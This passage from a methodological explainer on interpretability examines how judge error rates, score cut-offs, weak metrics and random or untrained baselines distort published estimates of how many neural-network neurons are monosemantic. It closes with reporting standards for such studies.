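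One study in the table does provide an estimate of s. Gale and colleagues asked volunteers to find a common object, animal or place in the images generated for each neuron. Only 59% of AlexNet's output neurons passed, although each is assigned exactly one class. In conv5, 4.3% passed. With s at 59% and e at zero, the corrected share for conv5 is about 7%. With e at 4%, it would be under 1%. The true s for conv5 is probably lower than 59%, because a neuron that responds only to a texture would fail a question about objects. A lower s would raise the corrected share.

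Estimating e requires neurons that are known to be polysemantic. A researcher could make some by choosing two output neurons for unrelated classes, putting their activations on the same scale, and taking the larger value for each image. The judge would see these artificial neurons mixed in with real ones. The artificial neurons would be easier to recognise than many hidden neurons, so the error rates would be approximate.

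The correction also adds uncertainty, because s and e are themselves estimates. For n neurons in the main sample, n₀ known polysemantic neurons and n₁ known monosemantic ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula becomes:

Var(m) ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − m)² e(1 − e)/n₀ + m² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − e)²

Suppose the raters in the SoLU study had judged 50 neurons of each known kind as well as the 240 ordinary neurons. With s at 90% and e at 10%, the corrected share would be 31%, plus or minus 11 points. With s at 70% and e at 30%, it would be 12.5%, plus or minus 32 points, which is nearly useless. The margin is so much wider with a poor judge because of the division by (s − e)², and rating thousands more ordinary neurons would not help much.

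### Why using the same judge may not be enough

Comparing two networks with the same judge is fair only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. With SoLU the rates may well differ, because it shrinks the weak activations that would otherwise reveal a second meaning. Suppose that 40% of neurons are monosemantic in both ordinary and SoLU models. If raters label 70% of monosemantic neurons and 10% of polysemantic ones as monosemantic in ordinary models, they will report that 34% of neurons are monosemantic. If those rates are 90% and 40% in SoLU models, they will report 60%. These hypothetical error rates reproduce almost the entire published gap, even though the true share is the same in both.

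Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind when language models graded exam answers. On biology questions, one judge's s − e was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Comparing the two models on these questions with one shared pair of error rates ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

The same thing could happen with neurons. Suppose 50% of neurons in network A and 45% in network B are monosemantic. The judge labels 30% of polysemantic neurons in both networks as monosemantic, but correctly labels 70% of monosemantic neurons in A and 80% in B. The observed monosemantic shares are then 50% for A and 52.5% for B, which wrongly puts B ahead. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% and 56%, which more than doubles the gap. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model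 before relying on a shared correction.

### Why a cut-off can give almost any share

If neurons' scores are spread continuously from 0 to 1, the share above the cut-off falls gradually from 100% to 0% as the cut-off rises, so a researcher can get any share by choosing the cut-off. If the scores instead form two groups with a gap between them, every cut-off inside the gap gives the same share.

| Score | Share at a lower cut-off | Share at a higher cut-off |
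|---|---|---|
| IoU, AlexNet conv5 | 67% at 0.03 | 33% at 0.05 |
| Explanation score, GPT-2 XL | 1.7% at about 0.71 | 0.6% at 0.8 |
| Response to one feature (r), one toy model | At least 50.5% at 0.9 | 50.1% at 0.999 |

In MIT CSAIL's list of AlexNet scores, 72 of the 256 neurons (28%) have a rounded IoU of 0.03, just below the usual cut-off of 0.04. Nobody has shown that these neurons differ in kind from those at 0.04, so the 39% figure mostly reflects the researchers' choice of cut-off.

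The toy model's neurons come much closer to forming two groups, so even a large change in the cut-off hardly affects the count. In some layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the explanation scores form two clusters, and a cut-off between them would also give a fairly stable count.

A better way to handle the cut-off may be to apply the error-correction formula at several values. Raising the cut-off lowers both s and e, because fewer neurons of either kind pass. If researchers measured s and e on known neurons at each value, the observed share would change but the corrected share should stay about the same. If it did not, the known neurons would not represent the rest of the layer well.

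### Whether the score can detect a bad description

A cut-off is useful only if the score it applies to is reliable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a neuron's description. Each test started with the correct labels for a concept, such as which images contain a dog, and then altered them. One test removed half of the labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The other added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, which imitates one that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

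Only five of the 18 metrics passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. The share of top examples that fit a description, which is close to what many human raters judge, failed completely when the description was too broad. The researchers illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

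| Description | Share of activating images that fit | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the activating images has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal". A broad word can hide polysemanticity by covering unrelated triggers. If a neuron fired only on the dogs and the flamingo, "animal" would fit every activating image, and the rater might accept the neuron as interpretable.

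Correlation also failed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on a mixture of top and random examples, the approach used for GPT-2 XL. Adding wrong labels lowered the score for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% on a uniform sample. A small random sample seldom contains the rare inputs that would reveal a mistake.

A score that passes both tests may still not measure polysemanticity, because an accurate description can name two unrelated concepts, such as "dog or flamingo".

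### Random and untrained baselines

A baseline shows how often a judge finds meaning where there should be little or none. The simplest baseline pairs neurons with the wrong descriptions. Kopf and colleagues did this for output neurons in four image models. Correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, while randomly chosen ones scored between 0.44 and 0.49, about what guessing would give.

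This is reassuring, but the test is easy because a random description is usually completely wrong. A polysemantic neuron is more likely to get a description that is half right. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on cats and cars, its description is "cat", and 1% of the ordinary photographs show cars. A generated cat picture would activate the neuron more strongly than nearly every photograph without a car and half of those with one, so the half-right description would score about 0.995, a problem the random baseline does not reveal.

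Random directions are a harder test. MIT CSAIL applied Network Dissection to what appears to be a rotated copy of AlexNet's conv4, in which each unit is a random mixture of hundreds of neurons. These units are about as polysemantic as a unit can be, and 13% of them passed, which gives a rough estimate of e for this method. The rate is probably higher for real polysemantic neurons, since a neuron with just two triggers should match a label more easily than a mixture of hundreds.

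Newer baselines come mainly from work on sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language model activations but froze some of the autoencoders' parts at random values. In one version, the features' directions were frozen. In another, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature were frozen, and training adjusted only the threshold and the directions used to rebuild the activations. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

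A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that training found the right units. The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. These results suggest that neuron studies need a random comparison too, although they don't directly measure how judges perform on neurons.

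Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model then used each feature's description to judge whether marked tokens in a text had activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially in larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control that kept the trained model's weights but gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared.

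Features from the random models tended to fire on one token or a few tokens. A single-token feature has one clear meaning even if the network learned nothing, so the judge would be right to pass it. The pass rate in an untrained network therefore shows how much of a figure could come from patterns already in the text, and is not an estimate of e.

### What a study must report

To make their figures comparable, researchers should define the population of neurons clearly by stating which layers they sampled, whether they recorded activations before or after the non-linear function, and how many neurons never fired. They should also name the dataset and give the number of examples per neuron and the range of activations those examples cover.

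Researchers should publish the judge's exact instructions, including how many exceptions a theme may have and how broad it may be. At least two judges should rate the same neurons independently. Any disagreement shows how much the figure depends on which judge rated the neurons, though judges can agree and still be wrong if both miss the same second meaning. The judges also need separate verdicts for "one concept", "several unrelated concepts" and "no theme found". With only two options, neurons that nobody understands are counted with neurons that have several clear meanings.

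If the method produces a score, the study should publish it for every neuron, as MIT CSAIL did for AlexNet. Other researchers can then recount the neurons at a different cut-off.

Finally, the judge should rate neurons with known meanings and random mixtures of neurons, without knowing which are which. The mixtures should fire about as often as real neurons, because firing rate can affect a unit's score. Researchers could then estimate s and e for each network and report the corrected share beside the observed one, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in both error rates.
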